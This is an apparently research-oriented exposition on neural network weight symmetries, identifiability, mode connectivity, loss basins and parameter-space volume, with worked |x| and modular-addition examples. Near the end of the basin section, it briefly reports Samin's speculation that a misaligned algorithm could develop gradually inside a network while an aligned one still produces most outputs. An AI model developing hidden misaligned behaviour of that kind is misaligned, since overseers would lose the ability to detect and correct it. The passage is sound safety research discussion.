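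For every such architecture, Phuong and Lampert construct a network whose outputs throughout the region can be matched by a "general" network of the same architecture only if that network is a reordered and rescaled copy of the first. General networks have no coincidences such as units that exactly cancel each other, and almost all weight settings are general.

The proof uses the function's folds, which are the places where its slope changes because a ReLU unit switches on or off. A unit in the first hidden layer creates a straight fold where its weighted sum is zero, and the position of the fold determines the unit's incoming weights and bias up to scale. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier ones. In the constructed network, we can tell from the pattern of crossings which folds come from the first layer. Once we know the first layer's weights, we can treat its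 outputs as new inputs and repeat the argument for the next layer.

The theorem implies that no other change of weights preserves the function of every network in such an architecture. A particular trained network may still be unidentifiable, meaning that its function doesn't determine its weights even up to reordering and rescaling.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions that apply to particular networks. If two networks of the same architecture meet these conditions and agree throughout a region of inputs, their weights match up to reordering and rescaling. The region can't be a finite test set. Roughly, the weight matrix of every hidden layer must have independent rows, every hidden unit must switch on or off somewhere in the region, and each switch must affect the output. The folds from later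 layers must never form a complete straight fold that could be mistaken for one from the first layer.

One of their counterexamples shows what can happen when the rows aren't independent. A network with two inputs and three hidden units computes

relu(2x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂).

The three quantities inside the relus add up to zero. Because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, reversing the sign of all three leaves the sum of the relus unchanged. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the original network computes 2 + 2 + 0 and the reversed one computes 0 + 0 + 4. Neither reordering nor positive rescaling turns one network into the other. The two networks match only because the three quantities sum to exactly zero, so a small change to one incoming weight would generally make their outputs differ.

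Other exceptions don't depend on a coincidence. Another example from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues has two hidden layers of one unit each and computes

relu(relu(x + a) − 1 − a).

This equals relu(x − 1) for every positive a. The first unit has a fold at x = −a, but the second unit is off there, so the fold doesn't affect the output.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that hidden folds also produce extra symmetries in wider networks. A first-layer fold must stay where it is if some second-layer unit is active at any point on it, but a completely hidden fold may be able to move. For a class of "bottleneck" networks with two hidden layers, they describe all the equivalent settings of a typical network. This gives an exact equivalence test that runs in time polynomial in the network's size. They also construct networks in which every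 pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network isn't.

Phuong and Lampert conjectured that their theorem would fail if layers were allowed to become wider. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves a similar result for networks compared on all possible inputs, requiring only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. Each such architecture has an open set of identifiable settings, so a small enough change to one of them gives another identifiable setting. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not parameter settings. The same architecture can also have an open set of settings with extra symmetries, even when no unit can be removed.

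These theorems apply to networks that compute exactly the same function, which trained networks almost never do. Phuong and Lampert suggest that many more parameter settings may be approximately equivalent, and that the networks people normally train may not have the well-connected folds their proof requires. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an example in which a sequence of networks computes functions ever closer to zero, yet any weights that produce those functions must grow without limit. Networks that compute nearly the same function can therefore have very different weights, even after we allow for reordering and rescaling.

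### Redundant units connect equivalent settings

Redundant units create many more equivalent settings. Farrugia-Roberts studies networks of the form

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ),

where aᵢ is a unit's outgoing weight, bᵢ its incoming weight and cᵢ its bias. He calls a setting reducible if a network with fewer units could compute the same function. This happens in four cases: a unit has a = 0 and contributes nothing, a unit has b = 0 and contributes a constant, two units have the same b and c, or two units have opposite b and c.

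His algorithm converts any setting into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all settings with the same function.

1. Set unused units to zero, add the contribution of constant units to d, and merge units whose incoming weights and biases are the same or opposite.
2. Reverse the signs of the remaining units where necessary to make every b positive.
3. Sort the units from the largest b to the smallest, and use c to break ties.

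Here are two networks with d = 0 and three units each, written as (a, b, c).

| Stage | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | (3, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0), (4, 2, 1) | (−4, −2, −1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 7, 5) |
| After merging and removal | (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (4, 2, 1) | (−4, −2, −1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) |
| After sign changes | (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) |
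| After sorting | (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) |

The canonical forms match, so both networks compute 4·tanh(2x + 1) + 2·tanh(x) for every x. For this architecture, two networks compute the same function if and only if their canonical forms match.

Redundancy also connects parameter settings that would otherwise be isolated. Suppose unit i is in use and unit k is blank, with all its weights at zero. We can move i's role to k in three straight-line steps. First, we change k's incoming weight and bias to match i's, which has no effect because k's outgoing weight is zero. Next, we shift the outgoing weight from i to k, which has no effect because both units now have the same activation. Finally, we set i's incoming weight and bias to zero. Three such moves can swap two working units, using a blank unit as temporary storage.

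Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a parameter setting is reducible, a path of straight segments connects it to any other setting with the same function, and the function stays the same along the path. If the function needs no more than half the available units, seven segments are always enough, because the parameters of many units can change at once.

Randomly chosen weights would almost never be exactly reducible. But trained weights aren't random, and training may favour simpler solutions. Settings close to a reducible one can also have nearly the same freedom, though Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how often trained networks come that close.

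### A continuous change from one algorithm to another

Moving a unit's work to another unit, or splitting it between two identical ones, hardly seems to change the algorithm. But networks that compute the same function with different algorithms can also be connected. For any t between 0 and 1, the following network computes |x|:

y = −t·x + (1 + t)·relu(x) + (1 − t)·relu(−x).

For positive x, the output is −tx + (1 + t)x = x, and for negative x it is −tx − (1 − t)x = −x. When t = 0, the network is A. When t = 1, the second unit has no outgoing weight, and setting its incoming weight to zero gives B. A and B are therefore connected by a continuous path of networks that all compute the same function, even though the swap test for single units treats them as different.

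| t | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 with the first unit deleted | Output after the swap from x = 5 into x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (network A) | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| ½ | 3 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 (same function as B) | 3 | −3 | 13 |

After the swap, the halfway network outputs 10.5, which neither A's algorithm nor B's would produce. There is no natural point on the path where one algorithm ends and the other begins. Whether all these networks count as parametric variants of one algorithm again depends on which maps between hidden activations we allow.

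### The frequencies in modular addition

An algorithm's constants can also vary without any symmetry or redundancy. One example is the method that adds numbers modulo p by adding angles. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 for their main network. With this p and a single frequency k, an answer that is off by e scores cos(2πke/113), so the correct answer scores 1.

Every k from 1 to 112 gives the right answer to all 12,769 questions. Because 113 is prime, multiplying the possible errors 1, 2, …, 112 by k and taking remainders only puts them in a different order. The best wrong score is therefore always cos(2π/113), and the gap between it and the right score is always

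1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015.

The choice of k determines which wrong answers come closest. When k = 1, they are off by 1 in either direction. When k = 5, they are off by 45 in either direction, because 5 × 45 = 225 is one less than a multiple of 113.

Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, but by how much depends on the combination.

| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score | Gap |
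|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.992 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 15 | 2 | 1.828 | 0.172 |
| 1, 15 and 20 | 3 | 2.158 | 0.842 |

Frequencies 1 and 2 are a poor combination because an answer that is off by one scores well on both. With frequencies 1 and 15, that answer scores only about 0.67 at frequency 15. The highest-scoring wrong answers are then off by seven or eight, and the gap between them and the correct answer is more than a hundred times wider than the gap with one frequency. A network could also widen the gap by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but that would amplify any noise already in the scores.

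Changing the frequency changes the scores, so it isn't a symmetry of the weights. For an answer that is one too high, the score is 0.998 at frequency 1 and 0.962 at frequency 5. The two networks are behaviourally equivalent if we compare only their top answers, but not if we compare all their scores to within 0.01. Frequencies 5 and 108 give identical scores, because 108 is −5 modulo 113 and an angle and its negative have the same cosine. That leaves 56 distinct nonzero frequencies and 27,720 ways to choose three of them.

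Some of these choices are related by a symmetry of the task. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 5a + 5b = 5c modulo 113 as well. We can build a frequency-5 network from a frequency-1 network by assigning the stored coordinates of 5a to a, for every number a, and relabelling the answers in the same way. Both networks have the same average loss over all possible questions, but their losses on a particular training set can differ.

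### Measuring the distance between two sets of weights

The raw distance between two sets of weights (the square root of the summed squared differences) can be misleading, as the |x| networks show. The last column of the table gives the distance after scaling each working unit's incoming weight to a size of 1 and matching the units as closely as possible.

| Network compared with A | Same function as A? | Raw distance | Distance after scaling and matching |
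|---|---|---|---|
| A with its units swapped | Yes | 2.83 | 0 |
| A with its first unit rescaled by g = 100 | Yes | 99.0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| C | No | 2.24 | 2.24 |

C is closer to A in raw distance than a reordered copy of A is, even though C computes a different function. Removing the known symmetries before measuring distance makes the comparison fairer.

1. Remove unused units and merge duplicates.
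2. Fix the scale of each relu unit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do this in their proof by giving each unit's incoming weights a total length of 1 and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate. For tanh units, fix the sign instead.
3. Match each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. Standard algorithms can find the best matching for one hidden layer. With several layers, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so we can't match each layer separately.
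4. For attention heads, compare the products QKᵀ and VO instead of the four separate matrices, and match the heads as well. If the model uses rotary position embeddings, the comparison also has to include the rotations between Q and K.

Sorting units into a canonical order works well for testing exact equality but less well for measuring distance. If two units have incoming weights of 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change to either weight can reverse their order. If their outgoing weights are very different, the sorted lists from before and after the change will look far apart. Matching units by distance avoids this problem, and is also usually done before interpolating between two networks.

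Even after matching, the distance depends on how we fix the scale of each unit's weights. A unit that computes 4·relu(x) can have incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 4, or of 2 and 2. Its distance from a unit that computes relu(x) with both weights at 1 is 3 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second. A distance of zero means the same thing under either convention, but we can interpret other distances only if we know which convention was used.

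A and B remain 2 apart after matching because their difference isn't a reordering or a rescaling. So a large distance doesn't show that two networks compute different functions, or whether they use different algorithms or the same algorithm with different constants. Two modular-addition networks, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 5, can be far apart until we relabel the numbers. Relabelling can't match a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 to one with frequencies 1, 15 and 20, because it preserves the score gap, which is about 0.02 for the first network and 0.84 for the second. To compare those networks, we have to read off their frequencies and check whether the same formula accounts for the rest of their weights.

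## Do separate low-loss regions hold separate algorithms?

People often picture training as movement over a landscape, where each point is a parameter setting and its height is the loss. In a forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, Samin argues against a common version of this picture, in which each algorithm has its own valley, or basin, and the network learns the algorithm of whichever basin it enters. This version predicts that networks in the same basin run the same algorithm and that networks in different basins run different ones. Whether these predictions hold depends heavily on what counts as a basin.

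### Paths, straight lines and barriers

*Model Merging* (2026) describes the loss landscape with sublevel sets, Ω_λ = {θ : L(θ) ≤ λ}, each containing every parameter setting with a loss of at most λ. On a broad definition, two solutions are in the same basin if a continuous path, straight or curved, connects them within Ω_λ. When such a path exists between two trained solutions, or modes, researchers call this mode connectivity. Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. reported it for image classifiers in 2018.

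A stricter definition allows only the straight line between two solutions, whose points are αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α from 0 to 1. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give a formula from Entezari and colleagues for the height of the barrier on this line:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }.

The loss barrier between two solutions is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between their parameters exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. If the barrier is about zero, the two solutions are linearly mode connected.

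The same loss landscape can count as disconnected under one definition and connected under the other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) puts models in the same basin if the straight line between them has no barrier, and says that training from random starting weights explores disconnected regions. In *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) allow curved paths and conclude that the low-loss space is fully connected.

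### Straight lines between the |x| networks

Under the straight-line definition, the |x| networks contradict both predictions. The table describes the halfway points of four lines that start at network A. The loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 3 and −3, and if a line has a barrier, the loss is highest halfway along it.

| Straight line from A to | Same algorithm as A? | Halfway outputs at 3 and −3 | Halfway loss |
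|---|---|---|---|
| A with its units swapped | Yes | 0 and 0 | 9 |
| A′ | Yes | 3.375 and 3 | 0.07 |
| B, idle unit with weights (0, 0) | No | 3 and 2.25 | 0.28 |
| B, idle unit with weights (−1, 0) | No | 3 and 3 | 0 |

The only line without a barrier joins two different algorithms, even though the highest barrier is between two copies of the same algorithm. The last two rows differ only in the incoming weight of B's idle unit. That weight doesn't affect B's output, but it determines whether the line has a barrier.

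The line in the last row is the continuous path from A to B described earlier, on which every network computes |x| exactly. The incoming weights stay at 1 and −1. If the direct path has weight c, the outgoing weights are 1 − c and 1 + c, with A at c = 0 and B at c = −1. At x = −3, the second unit produces the whole answer in A, the direct path produces it in B, and each produces half at the midpoint. If the algorithm depends only on which parts of the network contribute, A and B use different algorithms and all the networks between them share a third. If it also depends on how much each part contributes, every value of c gives a different algorithm.

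The line is flat because the output is linear in the other three weights once the incoming weights are fixed, so any weighted average of two exact solutions is also an exact solution. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) mentions linear systems as an exception to its claims about straight lines.

Curved zero-loss paths also connect A to its reordered copy, but every such path passes through a different algorithm. The first unit's incoming weight has to change from 1 to −1, so it must pass through zero, where the unit contributes nothing. The direct path and the other unit must then compute |x| without it, either as B does or with B's mirror image, x + 2·relu(−x).

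The number of separate regions also depends on the network's size. With one hidden unit, B and its mirror image are the only ways to compute |x|, apart from rescaling, and no zero-loss path joins them. Any path between them has to pass through a network of the form y = cx, which has a loss of at least 9 on the inputs 3 and −3. Adding a second hidden unit removes this barrier.

### Reordering units before drawing the line

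The straight line between a network and a copy with its units reordered can cross a high loss barrier, so a barrier between two separately trained networks is weak evidence that they learned different algorithms unless their units have been matched first. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once symmetries are accounted for.

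Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if networks are wide enough, SGD will very probably find solutions from a set in which any two are linearly connected after a suitable reordering of neurons (as stated in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, 2024). The weak form of the conjecture lets the reordering depend on both networks, so a reordering that lines up one network with a second may not line it up with a third.

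Ainsworth and colleagues' *Git Re-Basin* (2022) offers three algorithms for finding a good reordering. One of them, activation matching, works as follows.

1. Run both networks on the same inputs.
2. Match the units of one layer so that their activations are as similar as possible.
3. Reorder that layer in one of the networks, then repeat the process for the next layer.

Matching the layers one at a time avoids an impractical search over all combinations. Ainsworth and colleagues joined large ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with no barrier, and the matching took seconds to minutes. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cites their success with two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method didn't work for thin networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) also found a much bigger drop in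 performance after merging than the original paper had reported.

Transformers have more symmetries, such as invertible changes inside attention heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) finds that accounting for these can lower the barrier further than reordering does, or eliminate it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* reports that large pretrained models can still be linearly connected.

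The absence of a loss barrier between two networks is some evidence that they work alike inside. Lubana and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple case, relu networks with one hidden layer and fixed, equal outgoing weights. Two such networks with zero loss can be linearly connected only if corresponding units switch on for the same training inputs. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 4 in one network and −2 in the other. Halfway between them the sum is 1, so the unit outputs 1, but the average of its outputs in the two networks is 2. A mismatch can only lower a unit's output below this average, so other units can't make up the difference. However, networks whose units switch on for the same inputs may still use different algorithms. The units of A and B, for example, switch on for the same inputs if B's idle unit has an incoming weight of −1.

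### Do barriers separate different strategies?

Most early evidence for linear connectivity came from image classifiers, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that such connectivity doesn't always hold elsewhere. Juneja and colleagues looked for barriers between the hundred copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned. The copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI examples but differed widely on HANS, the test set that exposes shortcuts.

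For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at steps of one-tenth along the straight line between them, using 512 ordinary MNLI examples. They calculated the highest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap, and grouped models with small gaps between them. The models formed two clusters.

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
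|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

A network's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of the loss around the network did. The order of the units also doesn't seem to cause the barriers. Juneja and colleagues matched units within each attention head and found them already aligned, though they may have missed other reorderings.

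The pattern was less clear in their other experiments. A hundred BERTs trained to recognise duplicate questions also split into two clusters, but the clusters' average scores on a test with altered word order were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. Of 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one stood apart from the rest and did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. RoBERTa models, which have BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but didn't form clear clusters. So a barrier can indicate a difference that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, but barriers don't always sort models by strategy.

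Lubana and colleagues deliberately created a difference between networks by training some on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position gave away the correct answer, and others on the same images without boxes. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the accuracy of the first group but had no effect on the second. Straight lines between the two kinds of network had barriers, even after reordering.

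Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. This is a test of behaviour, so A and B would pass it despite their different intermediate steps. They conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if they aren't linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries. Taken literally, the conjecture is false for A and the version of B whose idle unit has weights (0, 0), because the two agree on every input but neither reordering nor rescaling removes the barrier between them. But the conjecture is about networks found by training, which may rarely have a unit with both weights at exactly zero.

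A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence that barriers matter in practice. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet on images, 70% of which had a box indicating the answer, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. To test whether it still relied on the boxes, they kept the box in each test image but replaced the picture behind it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 78.6% of the time. When they added a penalty that forced a barrier between the old and new weights, this fell to 8.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On another dataset, the same penalty sometimes made the network use that dataset's clue in reverse. Forcing a barrier therefore changed what the network relied on, but didn't determine what it relied on instead.

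### Curved paths around the barriers

Barriers on straight lines don't mean that the low-loss regions are separate. Lubana and colleagues also tried curves of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where θ₁₂ is a third set of weights, trained to keep the loss low along the whole curve. They easily found such curves between networks that used the boxes and networks that didn't. The curves stayed low only on the kind of data used to find them, and performance changed along them when the researchers moved the boxes or replaced the pictures.

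Juneja and colleagues likewise found curves of nearly constant loss between their two kinds of BERT model. Models along much of these curves performed poorly on HANS. On the broad definition, all these models are in one basin, even though it contains networks with very different strategies.

Tian and colleagues looked for low-loss paths by taking a small step from one network towards another, rescaling the weights to keep their variance constant, training briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeating this until the networks nearly coincided. They did this 200 times with a small digit classifier, 40 times with a ResNet and 10 times with a compact image Transformer. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path.

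These results support connectivity for networks trained in the same way, but a sample of pairs can't show that the low-loss region is "fully connected". The method sometimes failed when it started from a sharp minimum, where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly. The result also depends on the loss threshold, because a region that is connected at a loss of 0.1 could be in several pieces at 0.001. Along the ResNet paths, the training loss stayed low but the test loss rose, so the networks in the middle did worse on new images.

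*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies the same method to addition modulo 97, with a much lower threshold. The path between two independently trained networks kept the loss below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repeats gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all solutions below this loss form one connected region. Networks trained on this kind of task often use different frequencies, so such a path may well replace one set of frequencies with another. This needn't cause errors, because if two networks both give the right answer the highest score, any weighted average of their scores does too. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search for curved paths to generative models, which produce data such as images.

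### Does a path always exist?

For a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to see how spare units can connect two algorithms. Suppose the first network has enough idle units to hold a copy of the second. As when a blank unit takes over another unit's role, we first copy the incoming weights, then gradually reduce the first network's outgoing weights and increase the copy's. A fraction t of the way through, the output is

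(1 − t)·f₁(x) + t·f₂(x).

If f₁ and f₂ are both right on every training example, this mixture is too, so the loss stays at zero while both algorithms run in parallel.

Lubana and colleagues claim to prove something stronger, that even one extra unit per layer connects any two zero-loss solutions, whatever their mechanisms. Their proof relies on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021), and a commenter on Samin's post found a gap in the proof. Şimşek and colleagues assume that, at the smallest width that reaches zero loss, all solutions differ only in the order of their units, and they show that adding one unit per layer connects these solutions. Their assumption excludes solutions with different mechanisms, which Lubana and colleagues needed to cover.

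The claim could still be true despite the gap in the proof. In the one-unit |x| network, adding one unit was enough to connect B and its mirror image, even though they aren't reorderings of each other. That network has relu units and a direct path, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The commenter also found a partial repair in the other work that the proof cites, Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019). It proves that every sublevel set is connected under certain conditions, without assuming that all the smallest solutions are reorderings of one network. The first hidden layer needs two units for every training example, and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces the required width from 2N units to N + 1, where N is the number of training examples, and notes that the sublevel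 sets can be disconnected with only N units. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, this lowers the requirement from 100,000 units to 50,001. For narrower networks, the evidence for paths between different mechanisms is mainly experimental.

### A dispute about the word "basin"

Samin argues from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new questions. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuits for the general method begin to form near the start of training, while memorisation still determines almost all the answers. Samin concludes that a visible basin reflects whichever algorithm currently affects the loss most, and that another algorithm can develop while the network is still in that basin. Samin is unsure whether this extends to large language models, which have less spare capacity for their task.

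One commenter objected that Juneja et al. and Lubana et al. had found that models share a basin only if they generalise similarly. Another pointed out that those results concern straight paths between networks, and that Lubana et al. had connected dissimilar networks with curved paths.

Another reply defended the link between basins and algorithms by defining a basin much more strictly. Under this definition, points in the same basin must be related by internal symmetries and share intermediate representations. A network enters a different basin each time it adds or removes a piece of circuitry, so a network that groks passes through dozens of them. The commenter accepts that the zero-loss region is mostly connected, so much of the disagreement with Samin is about what to call its parts.

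| Meaning of "same basin" | A and B | The two clusters of BERT models |
|---|---|---|
| A low-loss path of any shape joins them | Same | Same |
| The straight line between them has no barrier | Same, if B's idle unit has weights (−1, 0) | Different |
| Internal symmetries relate them | Different | Different |

The strict definition guarantees "one basin, one algorithm", so no experiment could refute it. The loss also can't be used to tell where a basin ends. Reordering and rescaling never change c, so every point on the zero-loss line from A to B would be in its own basin. If only adding or removing a part counts as changing the algorithm, all the networks strictly between A and B share a basin, and A and B are each in a separate one. Such basins needn't be convex, meaning that they needn't contain the straight line between any two of their points. Rescaling turns A into A′, but the line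 between them has a barrier, which is a counterexample to the commenter's tentative suggestion that such basins may be convex.

Samin warns that shaping the landscape to give an algorithm with aligned behaviour a large basin might not make an AI system safer, because a misaligned algorithm with a lower loss could develop gradually while the aligned one still produces most of the outputs. This is speculation based on a small network, but it would be equally troubling if we redefined "basin" and described the process as passing through many narrow ones.

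Training also won't necessarily follow a low-loss path between two strategies. Juneja and colleagues tracked their duplicate-question models during fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the weaker cluster drifted towards the stronger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

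## Does training favour solutions that fill more of parameter space?

Low-loss regions can be large and connected, and a network could end training at many points in them. One proposal is to predict where it ends by comparing the volumes of parameter space that different solutions fill. If training resembled a random draw from all the parameter settings that fit the data, the chance of learning a particular function or algorithm would be proportional to the volume of the settings that implement it.

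### Counting the settings that fit

Suppose each of the five weights in the architecture from the |x| example can only be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁵ = 243 settings. If the training examples are x = 1, 2 and 3, with |x| as the target, 66 of these settings fit them perfectly. All 66 return x for positive inputs, but they differ on negative ones.

| Function for negative inputs | Settings | Share of the 66 |
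|---|---|---|
| x | 31 | 47% |
| 0 | 20 | 30% |
| 2x | 10 | 15% |
| −x, which makes the function \|x\| | 4 | 6% |
| 3x | 1 | 2% |

The function y = x has the largest share because the direct path can compute it alone, and there are many ways for the hidden units to contribute nothing. A random draw would therefore usually pick this function and get every negative input wrong.

Two of the four settings for |x| are network A and its reordered copy. The third computes −x + relu(x) + relu(x), which is network B with its work split between two units, and the fourth is the mirror image of the third. A random draw would therefore be twice as likely to give A's algorithm as B's.

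With continuous weights, we replace the count with an integral. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define the prior probability P(f) of a function f as the chance that randomly drawn weights compute it. If S is the training set, the posterior probability is

P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

for every function that fits S, and zero for every other function. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so it is the same for each of them. The differences between their posterior probabilities therefore come entirely from P(f), which is a volume weighted by how likely the random draw is to land in each part of it. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, point out that rescaling a network's weights doesn't affect this quantity, because it depends on the whole parameter space instead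 of one point.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested how closely SGD follows these probabilities. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 relu units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Starting from random parameters, they trained it on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They repeated this a million times. They treated two networks as having the same function if they gave the same 100 labels, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

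Drawing random weights until a network this large fits 10,000 images would take far too long. Mingard and colleagues instead estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches that of randomly initialised networks with infinitely wide layers. They drew a million functions from this distribution as well.

The two sets of probabilities were very similar. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both methods, and their probabilities under SGD and sampling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. An average function that fitted the training set had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared under both methods made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the sampled ones. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling.

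The match also held for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD, though it was less tight in some cases. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of how parameters map to functions, and that SGD makes only smaller adjustments, though these can still matter in practice. When the team trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches lowered it to 2.14%. With a different loss function, larger batches reduced the error.

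The proposed explanation for the match is that the functions' volumes differ enormously. SGD reaches each function from some set of starting points, and the size of this set doesn't have to be proportional to the function's volume. But if one function has a trillion times the volume of another, SGD will probably reach it from far more starting points too. Similarly, in RNA molecules, the shapes that random sequences produce most often are also the ones that evolve most often. The argument doesn't require training to settle into a steady state, so it can apply to these runs, which stopped as soon as they fitted the data.

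If the explanation is right, the match should weaken when volumes differ less, and it did weaken. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, test error was 13.4% after training but 5.8% under sampling. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the sampled results but only 24.3% of the trained ones, so most training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the sample.

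The experiment has other limits. The Gaussian process only approximates a finite network, and 100 test images with two possible labels describe a function only coarsely. Using many more images is impractical because doubling their number roughly squares the number of runs needed. The comparison also can't show whether SGD favours one algorithm over another that gives the same labels, because P(f) sums the volumes of all the algorithms for f.

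Zhang and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for a real network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Their problem was much smaller, with 128 possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer to each. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, the one with the highest prior probability gave the same answer to every input, and most of the others gave one answer to nearly all inputs. As in the |x| count, the functions with the most volume were very simple.

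Later work compared trained networks with networks found by random search, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that drawing random weights until a network fitted the training data gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's, though this was only practical with very few training examples. Peleg and Hein, who also used small training sets, found in 2024 that making networks wider improved generalisation only with SGD, so they attribute the benefit to SGD. Making networks deeper harmed generalisation under both methods, which they attribute to the architecture. Volume alone therefore doesn't account for everything that SGD does, even with small training sets.

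### How fast low-loss volume shrinks

Counting works if each setting either fits or doesn't. A real loss varies continuously, and the settings with exactly the lowest loss usually have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

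V(ε) ≈ C·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly. The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1, that adds a logarithmic correction when it is greater than 1.

Three simple losses show what these numbers mean. Each has two weights, a and b, between −1 and 1, so the total area is 4. The table gives the area where the loss is at most ε = 10⁻⁴.

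| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Low-loss region | Area | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | one point | disc of radius 0.01 | π × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| b² | a line | strip of width 0.02 | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | ½ | 1 |
| a²b² | two crossing lines | cross where \|ab\| ≤ 0.01 | 0.04 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.22 | ½ | 2 |

The loss a² + b² fixes both weights, while b² fixes only b and leaves a as a degenerate direction. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The exponent is therefore half the number of weights that the loss fixes, as long as the loss rises quadratically in each of them.

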